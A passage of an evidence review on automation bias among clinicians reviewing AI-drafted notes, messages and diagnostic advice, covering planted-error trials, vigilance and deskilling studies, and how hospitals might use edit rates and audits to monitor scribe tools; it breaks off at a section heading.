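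An oncologist who agrees with an AI draft sends the same reply as one who merely follows it. Researchers can distinguish the two by giving some physicians correct advice and others wrong advice on the same case. If physicians judge independently, the two groups should give similar answers.

### Randomised trials with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians registered in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half the physicians, chosen at random, could consult unmodified recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The other half could consult recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

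| | Sound advice | Wrong advice in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, physicians named the correct diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice, compared with 90.5% in the other group. This is an estimate, because a physician who spotted one error may have started to distrust the sound advice too. It may also overstate physicians' resistance to the wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the correct diagnoses may have come from physicians who never read the wrong advice.

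*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial, tested whether warnings help. In it, 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, plus a rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The researchers derived the ratings and colours from the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

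The researchers see this as a way to preserve clinical judgement, but the coloured lights also show the physician which advice to doubt, so some of the gain may come from three extra AI reviewers. Both groups received wrong advice, so the trial can't show how much of the harm from that advice the warnings undid. If similar lights on message drafts led clinicians to correct more errors, the edit rate would rise and patients would be safer.

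### Answering first and then seeing the advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw an AI system's choice and the sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported that choice, and could change their own answer. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not place errors in the AI system's answers, so any errors were its own.

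The advice raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. In the 48 decisions where the physician was initially right and the AI system was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 31 (64.6%). Physicians who thought that none of the cited sources supported the wrong answer kept the correct one in 23 of 25 decisions, compared with 8 of 23 for those who thought that at least one source supported it.

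The numbers are small, and a physician who was already wavering may have read the sources more generously. But the result matters for drafts that link each fact to a source, as NYU's hospital summaries now do. Such a link helps a resident who reads the original note carefully, but one who only glances at the note and sees that it covers roughly the right subject may trust a wrong sentence more than she would have without the link.

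The rate of harm in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) looks much lower, but it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the advice was right or the expert was already wrong. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was not a language model. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement on whether the percentage was above or below 25%. Counted in the same way, the dermatology physicians gave up a correct answer in 23 of 736 decisions, or 3%. Among the decisions where they could be misled, the rate was 17 of 48, or 35%. People can therefore be likely to follow wrong advice when it appears, even if harmful changes are rare overall.

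*Augmentation or erosion* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the shares were 79.7% and 19.8%.

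| Experiment | Task | Correct despite wrong text or advice |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues' simulation | Edit a drafted reply | About 33% |
| Dratsch and colleagues' experiment | Rate a mammogram with a suggestion | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| Trial in Pakistan | Diagnose a case with optional advice | About 62% (estimate) |
| Chanda and colleagues | Answer alone, then reconsider | 65% of those who were right at first |

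The tasks differ too much for a strict ranking, but in the two settings with the highest figures, physicians had some protection from wrong advice. The dermatology physicians had already reached their own answer, and the physicians in Pakistan could leave the advice unread. A physician who opens a message draft often reads the proposed answer before working out her own. A clinician with a scribe draft has already talked to the patient and usually formed a view, so the catch rate for message drafts may understate the rate for visit notes.

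### Radiology reports and clinical notes

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), three readers, one a certified radiologist and two in training, reported on 20 chest CT scans. They started some reports from a standard template describing a normal chest and others from a draft that GPT-4 had adapted from the original report, with one to three errors deliberately inserted in half the cases. A radiologist who had not taken part reviewed the signed reports for clinically significant errors.

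The median time per report fell from 573 to 435 seconds with drafts. The averages imply about 8 significant errors in the 30 reports that began as drafts and 11 in the 29 that began as templates, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If about 15 of the 30 drafts contained placed errors, the readers started with 15 to 45 placed errors and probably removed at least half. The catch rate can't be calculated more exactly because the reviewer counted only significant errors, and some of the placed ones may have been minor.

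Several features of the experiment made errors easier to catch than they would be in a message draft. The scan opened automatically beside the report, and interpreting it was the readers' main job. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, right or wrong, so a false finding would stand out. A missed finding would leave only the usual unhighlighted sentence about a normal lung. Four of the researchers work part-time for a radiology AI company that one of them co-founded. The researchers describe the study as a pilot that can't settle whether radiologists stay vigilant.

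Finding an error in a finished clinical note is hard even for doctors who know to look for one. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection of clinical texts, about half of which contain a single inserted error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug. The texts came from medical exam questions and real notes at three hospitals, and none were AI drafts. Two doctors checked 569 of them, saying whether each contained an error and, if so, which sentence it was in.

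The two doctors correctly judged whether a text contained an error 79.6% and 71.6% of the time. These figures include sound texts that the doctors correctly left alone, so they don't measure the share of errors caught. When the doctors also had to identify the right sentence, their scores fell to 65.9% and 66.8%. If half the texts were flawed, the first doctor could have located 32% to 73% of the errors, and the second 34% to 90%. The low figures apply if the doctors never raised a false alarm, and the high figures apply if they flagged every flawed text but sometimes chose the wrong sentence. The researchers would have to publish separate results for flawed and sound texts to narrow these ranges.

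In the hospital notes, each placed error contradicted at least two other parts of the text, so an attentive reader could find it without having met the patient. Many errors in AI drafts don't contradict the rest of the text. For example, a draft with "twice a day" where the physician said "once" can still be consistent.

### False statements and omissions

*ReXErr* (2024), on errors in AI radiology reports, describes false findings and omissions as likely to go unnoticed, and references to nonexistent earlier scans as easier to detect. It cites other work for these claims and did not measure detection itself. Experiments that compare catch rates for different types of error give less support than one might expect to the common view that omissions are the hardest to catch.

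Biro and colleagues' simulation included both inaccuracies, such as the outdated vaccination guidance, and harmful omissions, such as the missing warning about ketoacidosis. Of the 20 physicians, 15 missed the error in the ketoacidosis draft, the most for any draft, but at least 13 missed the error in each of the others. A difference of at most two physicians could easily be chance. The inaccuracies may have been hard to spot. A misspelled drug name changes only a letter or two, and a physician can't recognise outdated guidance without knowing the current version.

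The two urgent cases were also an unusual kind of omission, because the symptoms that the draft failed to act on were in the patient's message on the screen. A physician could have caught the problem by reading the message and deciding what she would do. When a scribe leaves out a symptom that the patient mentioned aloud, the physician has to rely on memory unless the system keeps a transcript.

The closest figures for that second kind come from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which tests language models as automatic checkers of clinical notes. It cites an experiment in which physicians who reviewed notes without the source document caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. The best automatic checkers did no better. They found 24.6% to 36.9% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% to 6.2% of sound notes. People did better in other experiments, but the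 tasks were easier.

A low catch rate for omissions limits the overall catch rate. In the test of five scribes by Anderson and colleagues, 76% of the errors were omissions. If clinicians caught 30% of these and every false statement, their overall catch rate would be only about 47%. Clinicians who took part in the visit should do better than reviewers who neither attended nor saw a transcript, but no figure here measures the difference.

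### Error frequency and real patients

Researchers choose how often errors appear in these experiments, and they need enough errors to get a measurable result. Significant errors appeared in 22% of the message drafts in Biro and colleagues' simulation, and in half the cases in the two trials of diagnostic advice and the radiology experiment. By comparison, the physicians at UC Davis reported a serious error in 5.3% of real scribe drafts.

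The true gap may be smaller, since the UC Davis physicians could report only what they noticed. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes and found invented content in 1.47% of them, and 44% of that content was significant. If such sentences were spread at random, about 18% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one significant invention, close to the rate in the message simulation. They probably cluster in notes from difficult visits, so the share of affected notes would be lower. Reviewers may also pay less attention when errors are rare, so they may catch a smaller share of errors in everyday use than in these experiments.

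Real AI errors also differ from placed ones. *LLM Judges* notes that a placed error is usually the only one in its text, while a real note may contain several. A clinician who finds one mistake may read the rest more closely and catch others. On notes from real vendors, the paper's automatic checkers detected more errors but also raised many more false alarms.

Using simulated patients could bias the results in either direction. A physician in a simulation has never met the patient, may not be able to open the chart, and knows that a careless reply will hurt nobody. But she also knows that researchers will look at her work, and she has no other patients waiting. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised research on AI diagnostic support has used fixed written cases or structured tasks, although physicians normally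 gather information and form hypotheses at the same time.

Some of the models used in these experiments are also now old. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 in 2023, and the first trial in Pakistan used GPT-4o in 2025. A model's age matters less for placed errors than for natural ones, because the researchers decide what the error is. A newer model would probably make the rest of the draft more accurate and better written, which could make a placed error easier to spot by contrast or easier to overlook because everything else seems right. The trial with ChatGPT-5.1 doesn't show which effect is stronger, because it had no group with error-free advice to compare with the previous year's trial.

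## How scrutiny changes with time pressure, habit and loss of skill

An experiment that plants errors in drafts measures how well a physician checks them on one afternoon. In a clinic, she signs drafts for months, often between patients. She may come to trust the system, run short of time, or lose some of the skill that checking requires. Any of these would lower the share of errors she catches, even if the drafts stayed the same.

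### Habit and rare errors

In the classic aviation experiments on complacency, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system dealt with engine faults (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*). The system occasionally missed a fault, which the volunteers had to notice. They caught about 33% of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it switched between high and low every ten minutes. When watching for faults was their only task, they caught nearly all of them.

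A physician with a scribe is closer to the volunteers who caught a third, because the drafts are about equally good from one day to the next and she reviews them while other work waits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an overview of research by an international group of experts, describes how people in such settings overlook problems that the system doesn't flag and act on its wrong advice. With a drafted note, a physician would miss an omission or accept a false statement. Automation bias also appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so a percentage from a flight simulator doesn't carry over to a clinic.

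People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects in cluttered images, much as airport screeners look for weapons, and varied the share of images that contained a tool. The last column of the table is derived from the other two.

| Images with a tool | Tools missed | Tools missed per 1,000 images |
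|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

People searching for a rare object, including specialists, tend to stop sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting it. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted mammograms with known diagnoses into routine breast screening, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, compared with 12% in a test where half the cases were cancers.

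Better drafts could therefore lower the catch rate, because they make errors rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that an upgrade cuts the share of drafts with a consequential error from 20% to 2%, and that the share of errors missed rises by the same factor as in the mammography study, from 30% to 75%. Clinicians would correct 5 drafts per 1,000 instead of 140, and sign 15 with an error instead of 60. Patients would be better off, but signed errors would fall only by a factor of four, while corrections would fall by a factor of 28. Signed errors would increase only if the share missed rose by a larger factor than the error rate fell, which the search experiments don't show.

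These numbers may not apply to text. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when people could take back their last answer, so some misses were slips by people who had fallen into a rhythm. A physician can fall into the same rhythm with a "sign" button, but correcting a signed note takes an addendum, which is more trouble than a second key press. A searcher also knows what a tool looks like, while a physician has to compare a plausible sentence with her memory of the visit.

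No experiment on clinical drafts appears to have varied the share of drafts with errors and measured how many errors reviewers caught. Biro and colleagues showed every physician the same share of flawed drafts. They suspect, as quoted in Medical Economics, that vigilance dropped because most drafts were sound. That fits the aviation research, but it remains a conjecture because no group saw a higher or lower share of flawed drafts. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) makes the stronger claim that a scribe that was wrong half the time "would keep you sharp". It cites the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, which warned in 2025 that clinicians are prone to automation bias when they accept a scribe's notes as accurate and complete. The warning is sensible, but neither source includes a measurement.

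### Time pressure

Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies*, asked five radiologists to read CT scans at their normal pace and at about twice that pace. The share of scans with major misses rose from 10% at the normal pace to about 27% at the faster one. The sample was very small, and the radiologists worked without AI drafts or advice.

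In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts estimating tumour cells gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice about equally often with and without time pressure. Their estimates seemed to be further from the truth when they had to hurry, but there were too few usable cases for a proper statistical test. If this effect is real, counting how often people follow wrong advice would miss part of the harm, because people in a hurry move further towards it.

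Nobody seems to have tested how reviewers of drafted clinical text perform when given different amounts of time with the same flawed drafts. Small and colleagues gave every resident in their NYU study three minutes, so their results can't show whether a fourth minute would have helped.

Recorded review times are short. In *Editing with AI*, doctors took about 28 seconds to edit a drafted answer to a patient and 52 seconds to write one themselves. The drafts averaged 356 characters, or roughly 60 words, which a typical adult reads in about 15 seconds. That leaves about 13 seconds to check the content and change it. Most of the doctors made minimal edits.

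In *AI in Clinical Practice*, slides for an April 2026 National Academies workshop, the emergency physician John Lee describes a physician who signs a scribe note after five seconds between patients. In that time she could read about 20 words, and the typical draft in the Melbourne emergency department had 168. Lee gives no source for the five seconds, so the figure should be read as an illustration of a worry, not a measurement.

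Hospitals could make the pressure worse by filling the time that a scribe saves. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) followed 1,868 physicians in an academic network of six hospitals as they gained access to Abridge's scribe in stages between May 2024 and November 2025. Physicians spent less time writing notes and saw five or six more patients a month. Their billed work rose by about 21%, partly because they recorded more visits as complex. The extra visits, about one every four working days, are a small burden by themselves.

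Other hospitals saw less change. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*, a summary of a study of several academic health systems, reports that the extra patients brought in $167 a month per clinician. Neither study shows whether clinicians who saw more patients checked their drafts less.

The best-known argument against relying on review is *The Limits of Clinician Vigilance as an AI Safety Bulwark* (JAMA, 2024), by Julia Adler-Milstein, Donald Redelmeier and Robert Wachter. They argue that health systems can't count on clinicians to catch the errors of a system that is usually right, because people are bad at staying alert for rare failures, especially when they are busy. Careful checking also uses up some of the time that hospitals buy drafting tools to save.

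Scribe notes may be easier to review than the argument assumes, because the reviewer took part in the conversation and usually remembers it. This advantage shrinks as the day goes on, and in the network of emergency departments described earlier, clinicians often completed notes many hours after the visit.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, studied primary care clinicians who received reminders and warnings from their record system. The clinicians accepted fewer alerts as the number per visit rose, particularly when the same alerts were repeated. But the researchers found no effect of workload itself, and clinicians did not grow steadily less responsive to newly introduced alerts. Habituation is therefore not inevitable, though this finding may not carry over to AI drafts, because an error in a draft does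 not interrupt the clinician as an alert does.

Vendors have mostly responded by trying to remove errors before a clinician sees them. Aslim and colleagues describe a second AI model at Abridge that compares each draft with the transcript and deletes or rewrites unsupported claims. In the company's own tests, it detected 97% of invented statements, compared with 82% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Physicians can also highlight any part of a note to see the matching passage of the transcript. Reducing invented statements helps, but a checker that looks for unsupported claims won't find omissions, and the invented statements that remain will be rarer and so probably easier to miss.

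### Loss of skill

The strongest evidence that routine use of AI can erode a clinical skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where, at the end of 2021, doctors started using software that highlights possible growths on the screen. A trial at the centres assigned examinations to AI or no AI by date, so the doctors still did some without AI. The researchers compared the adenoma detection rate in unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. This rate is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

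| Examinations | Patients | With an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after it arrived | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI assistance fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

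However, the comparison across the two periods was not randomised, and more than the software changed. The centres did 1,382 of these examinations in the later period, 74% more than before, so the doctors may have been busier. The patients may also have differed in ways other than age and sex. The last row of the table gives some support to both possibilities, because even with the software, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it was introduced. That gap could be due to chance, but if it is real, something other than lost skill was probably lowering detection in both groups. Three months is also very little time for doctors with that much experience to lose an ability. They may instead have got used to waiting for the highlighted box and paid less attention without it, which would be closer to complacency and might pass quickly.

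Reading a note is a different task from watching a video of a bowel. An equivalent study of scribes would ask clinicians to write notes unaided before they got a scribe and again a year later, and have others rate the notes blind. No such study seems to exist, and research on scribes is thin. Medical Economics reported in September 2026 that a University of Edinburgh review of how clinics introduce scribes screened 1,333 search results and kept 27 articles, 13 of them empirical.

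The available evidence on writing and reasoning is indirect. Yazdany's slides, from the same workshop as Lee's, compare two treatment plans for lupus. The plan written before she used the scribe explains why the physician wants to reduce steroids first, what to try if a drug upsets the patient's stomach, and which finding would call for a dermatologist. The plan written with the scribe is a list of orders. Yazdany doesn't use the scribe for the plan because, for her, writing it is part of the thinking. The two notes are examples chosen to make a point, and a physician may have done reasoning that isn't in the note.

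The slides also cite *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026), a study of mental health care in primary care practices. Notes written with a scribe recorded more symptoms, but clinicians acted on them less often. Perhaps clinicians think less about symptoms they didn't write down themselves. It is at least as likely that scribes record mild complaints that a physician would have left out because they needed no action.

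Some doctors notice that AI drafts affect them. One participant in *Editing with AI* thought that the drafted answers "can manipulate our thinking". In *I Was an Enthusiastic Early Adopter of AI Scribes*, benngooch, who later gave them up, found it harder to pick up a case again after six weeks because the notes no longer felt like his own. If this is common, the harm would appear at the next visit, and neither note's edit rate would reflect it.

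Lost skill would be hard to see in edit data. A physician who no longer notices that a draft lacks a differential diagnosis makes fewer additions, but so does a physician whose scribe has started to include one.

### Records that follow editing for months

Aslim and colleagues have one of the longest records of how much drafted text physicians keep. Their acceptance rate is the share of the drafted text that physicians leave unaltered, in the notes they decide to use. In the raw data, the rate jumps to between 80% and 90% as soon as physicians get the scribe and stays there for more than a year. A separate analysis, which compares each physician with herself and adjusts for the calendar month, suggests a steady rise since the first month:

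| Physicians | After 2–5 months | After 6–12 months |
|---|---|---|
| All | +4.0 points | +10.8 points |
| Primary care | +18.1 points | +30.5 points |
| Other specialties | +1.5 points | +7.3 points |

The flat figures and the rising ones can't both measure the same thing. Primary care physicians already accepted 80% to 85% of the text at the start, so a rise of 30.5 points would take them past 100%. The estimated rise may partly reflect physicians starting to use the scribe. The data cover 1,868 physicians over 19 months, or 35,492 physician-months, and only 10,004 of those come after a physician got access. The analysis of acceptance uses 27,639, so most of these must come from before the physician had the scribe, when the researchers counted acceptance as zero. The flat raw figures are therefore probably the better guide.

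Aslim and colleagues interpret the rise as growing reliance and see it as a good sign, partly because experienced physicians also rated their notes more favourably. But that claim rests on how often physicians rated a note, not on how many stars they gave. The average rating was about 3.4 out of 5, which is modest for text that physicians mostly left alone. Nobody checked the notes for errors, so the data fit both better drafts and less careful review.

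The Swedish data show no clear trend either. In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, the median editing time was 93 seconds per note and did not fall significantly as clinicians kept using the scribe. This doesn't rule out complacency, because the median leaves out notes with no logged edit. If a clinician edits every note in January but signs half of them unread in June, the unread notes drop out and the median can stay the same.

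*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* has the longest follow-up in emergency care. It covers 14 emergency departments in one American health system from May 2024 to June 2025, then tracks use until early 2026. In the main study period, the median user used the AI scribe for 16% of their notes. About a year after the full rollout, 202 of 414 clinicians were active users, and 77% of those used it for more than 40% of their notes. The follow-up did not measure editing time again, and the researchers did not check the notes for accuracy at any point. Growing use could therefore mean that clinicians had learned where the scribe works well, or that they had stopped worrying about where it works badly.

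At the University of California, San Francisco, Yazdany's group tracks how editing changes over time, separately for the history and the plan. The average progress note there has grown from 5,683 to 5,961 characters, or about 5%. Clinicians trimming drafts less could explain the growth, but so could a scribe that records more of what patients say.

### Innocent reasons for less editing

Better software is the most obvious explanation for a falling edit rate that doesn't involve less scrutiny, and the easiest to separate from habit. A physician with ten months' experience and a colleague who started last month get drafts from the same model, so an upgrade can't explain a difference between their edit rates. Aslim and colleagues therefore adjust for the calendar month. This adjustment can miss some differences in software, because Abridge first releases a new model to a small group of trained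 early adopters, who may then get better drafts than everyone else. However, Abridge's models don't learn automatically from physicians' edits, so the drafts don't gradually adapt to each physician's taste in that way.

Abridge's software draws on the patient's earlier notes. When a patient returns, the new draft can repeat material that the physician has already corrected and signed, so it needs fewer changes. *KnowBench* (2026), which proposes the share of drafted text that clinicians keep as a benchmark for clinical AI, reports that they kept 97.99% of it. It notes that some of this text was carried forward from the previous visit or was standard wording that clinicians never intended to edit. If a physician changes 30 words in a 150-word draft, she has changed 20% of it. If the draft also includes 150 words from her last note that she leaves alone, the same 30 changes make up 10%.

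Carried-forward text is harmless only if the earlier note was correct. Lee warns in his slides that a system that reads old notes treats an uncorrected error as established history. The physician then sees the error in both the draft and the record, and has less reason to question it.

Templates can have a similar effect. The 14 emergency departments introduced a new note template along with the scribe, and rearranged the history, examination and plan to fit the scribe's output. Clinicians who used to move text between sections would have had less to move, even with no change in the model. All the emergency clinicians used the new template, so the researchers could still fairly compare notes written with and without the scribe in the later period. A hospital that tracks only edits to scribe drafts can't make this comparison.

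Clinicians also learn to speak for the scribe, and some at UC Irvine described narrating their examinations aloud. Measurements by Aslim and colleagues seem to fit this, as recordings were about one minute longer per note after two to five months and three minutes longer after six to twelve. The estimate comes from the same kind of analysis as the rise in acceptance, so it may have the same flaw. Visits also became more complex, and complex visits take longer to talk through. Still, interviews independently support the idea that clinicians learn to speak for the scribe, and there is no reason to think that speaking more clearly makes them check less carefully.

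The average also falls if heavy editors leave. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, the 207 clinicians removed an average of 32 everyday terms per section, counting each clinician equally. Without the 28 heavy editors, the average would be 16.

Few clinicians seem to stop using a scribe entirely. In the emergency network, 20 clinicians had stopped by the follow-up, or 9% of those who had ever used the scribe. Partial withdrawal is probably more common. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, for example, describes clinicians who used the scribe only for the sections they trusted. Mass General Brigham reports that clinicians who used a scribe in more than half of their visits cut their documentation time by three times as much as adopters overall, but only 32% of adopters used it that often.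 Practice may have made them faster, or they may have used it so often because their drafts needed little work from the start. In the second case, their notes count for more in each month's average.

Changes in who uses a scribe can also hide a decline in careful checking. In the emergency network, two or three pilot clinicians finished their notes 8.6 hours sooner than their colleagues. After the rollout, 166 users finished theirs only 3.6 hours sooner, probably because less enthusiastic clinicians had joined, although the pilot group was too small to be sure. Similarly, if clinicians who like to rewrite join just as the first users begin to skim, the overall edit rate could stay level while the first users miss more errors.

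## Using the rates to monitor a deployed tool

A slow fall in the edit rate can have many causes, but a sudden change usually has few, because hundreds of clinicians rarely change their habits at once. If the share of notes edited jumps from 57% to 67% on the day a vendor updates its scribe, a change in the software is probably the cause. About 200 notes each from before and after the update are enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

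If the edit rate jumps one day, the drafts may have got worse, but the hospital may instead have introduced a new template, or the vendor may have started counting edits differently. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (Biro, Pines and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises hospitals to track software versions and repeat their tests after updates. Two of the five researchers behind it work for Suki, a scribe vendor. CHAI asks organisations to record the model version and settings behind the draft for every visit. Without that record, a hospital may not know which clinicians had the new version on a given day.

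Edit rates can also show where drafts fail. If orthopaedic surgeons discard 45% of their drafts and everyone else discards 10%, the surgeons' drafts clearly don't suit them, though a clinician who discards a draft is unlikely to sign its mistakes. The rate doesn't show why the drafts fail. The model may not know the specialty's terms, the screen may make corrections awkward, or the microphone may work badly in a noisy plaster room. Biro, Pines and colleagues separate these causes because each needs a different remedy.

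A third use is to find clinicians who may be signing drafts unread. A physician who has signed her last 300 drafts unchanged may instead be correcting them somewhere the log doesn't cover, so the hospital should check before accusing her. If she reads none of them and 20% contain a consequential error, a reviewer who checks 20 of her signed notes has only about a 1% chance of finding no error. If 5% contain one, that chance is 36%, and the reviewer would need to check about 60 notes to be reasonably sure of finding one.

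### Heavily edited and unedited notes

Taylor and colleagues suggest watching both heavily edited and unedited notes for signs that physicians have become less vigilant. A rise in unedited notes is a plausible sign of this, but a rise in heavily edited notes more naturally suggests worse drafts, which the team also wants to detect.

The median edit rate can stay the same even when physicians leave more notes unedited and heavily edit more of the others. Suppose that in January physicians leave 150 of 1,000 notes unedited and change more than 22% of the words in another 250. In June, they leave 250 of 1,000 unedited and change more than 22% of the words in another 350. If half the notes still have less than 9% of their words changed, the median stays at 9%. Some physicians may have stopped checking drafts while others struggle with worse ones, but a manager who sees only the median would conclude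 that nothing had changed.

Taylor and colleagues don't set a threshold for heavy editing. A hospital could set one for each specialty, at the level that a quarter of that specialty's notes exceeded in the first months, so that surgeons who always rewrite their drafts don't trigger an alarm every week.

### Telling better drafts from weaker checking

To find out why edits have fallen, a hospital needs at least one measurement that doesn't depend on what the signing clinician noticed.

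The most direct method is to have a second clinician independently compare each draft, and then the signed note from the same visit, with the transcript. If she finds consequential errors in 20% of the drafts and 13% of the signed notes, the original clinicians removed about 35% of the errors, assuming they added none. Unedited notes need only one reading because the draft and the signed note are identical.

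To have an 80% chance of detecting that the share of signed notes that were faulty had halved from 13% to 6.5%, the hospital would have to check about 320 notes in each period. At ten minutes a note, that would take 53 hours per period. The reviewers must also keep to one standard, since Fox and colleagues found that a stricter instruction more than tripled the share of notes judged to have errors.

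CHAI wants a safety review whenever a signed note turns out to contain an error that could cause moderate or severe harm, and sets a target of zero known significant errors at sign-off. A hospital that doesn't check for errors will meet that target, because only known errors count. The standard for drafts is also loose. Before launch, CHAI wants them to contain well under 3.0 such errors per visit, a figure from tests with simulated patients, so a scribe that averaged one potentially harmful error per draft could pass.

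**Review time.** Logs of how long a draft was open can show that a clinician didn't read all of it, but they can't confirm that she did. At the speed assumed in the Melbourne emergency department study, a typical 168-word draft takes 42 seconds to read. A physician who had it open for ten seconds can't have read it all, but one who had it open for three minutes may have been doing something else. A hospital could therefore track the share of notes that clinicians sign in, say, less than a quarter of the reading time. If that share rises as edits fall, weaker checking becomes a more likely explanation for the fall in edits.

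Timing has to start when the draft opens. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, which covers a network of 14 emergency departments, measures editing time from the first keystroke or cursor placement. That is reasonable for measuring work, but it leaves out the reading that comes before.

Complaints help a hospital decide what to check, but a lack of them is weak evidence that the drafts are good, because clinicians can complain only about errors they notice. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) says complaints and reports of serious incidents are unlikely to be sufficient on their own.

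In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, a paper by Suki staff, AI checkers counted defects in 1,446 notes that clinicians had rated from 1 to 5. Notes with higher ratings had fewer defects on average, but the correlation was only −0.15, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect one. By the checkers' count, even notes with the top rating left out about 21% of the relevant facts from the visit, and the transcript did not support about 6% of their sentences. These figures are rough because the checkers make mistakes and clinicians choose which notes to rate, but they still suggest that a high rating is poor evidence that a note is complete.

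If the same clinicians edit less from March to June on the same model version, the reason may be habit or learning to speak in a way that suits the AI scribe, but it can't be an upgrade. If the vendor gives half the clinicians a new version in March and the rest in April, the hospital can compare how much each half's editing changed during March. Habits should drift at about the same pace in both halves, so a difference points to the software, especially if the order was assigned at random.

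### An estimate from placed errors

If a hospital has tested its clinicians with placed errors, it can estimate how many real errors they miss. Suppose reviewers have sorted the edits and found that clinicians corrected a consequential error in 7% of drafts. In a test, the same clinicians corrected 35% of the placed errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, then:

share of drafts with an error = share corrected ÷ catch rate = 7% ÷ 0.35 = 20%

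share signed with an error = 20% − 7% = 13%

For every error that clinicians corrected, they signed almost two. The share edited can't stand in for the 7% in this calculation.

Repeating the test can show why corrections have fallen:

| | Drafts corrected | Catch rate | Drafts with an error | Signed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 7% | 35% | 20% | 13% |
| June, if drafts improved | 3.5% | 35% | 10% | 6.5% |
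| June, if checking weakened | 3.5% | 17.5% | 20% | 16.5% |

The estimate is sensitive to the catch rate. If the 35% comes from 200 placed errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 42%, which puts the share signed with an error between about 10% and 18%. With only 50 placed errors, that share could be anywhere from about 8% to 25%.

A larger problem is that placed errors may be easier to find than real ones. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, software checkers found a median of 95% of the defects placed in sample notes, but the checkers for misplaced text found only 13% of the cases that clinicians had complained about in real notes. That test was harsh, because clinicians often meant something vaguer than one sentence in the wrong section, and it involved software, not people. But if clinicians also found real errors harder to spot and caught only 20% of them, 35% of drafts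 would have had an error and clinicians would have signed 28% of drafts with an error still in them, more than twice the first estimate. The placed errors should therefore resemble those an audit has found, including omissions.

### Placing errors in live work

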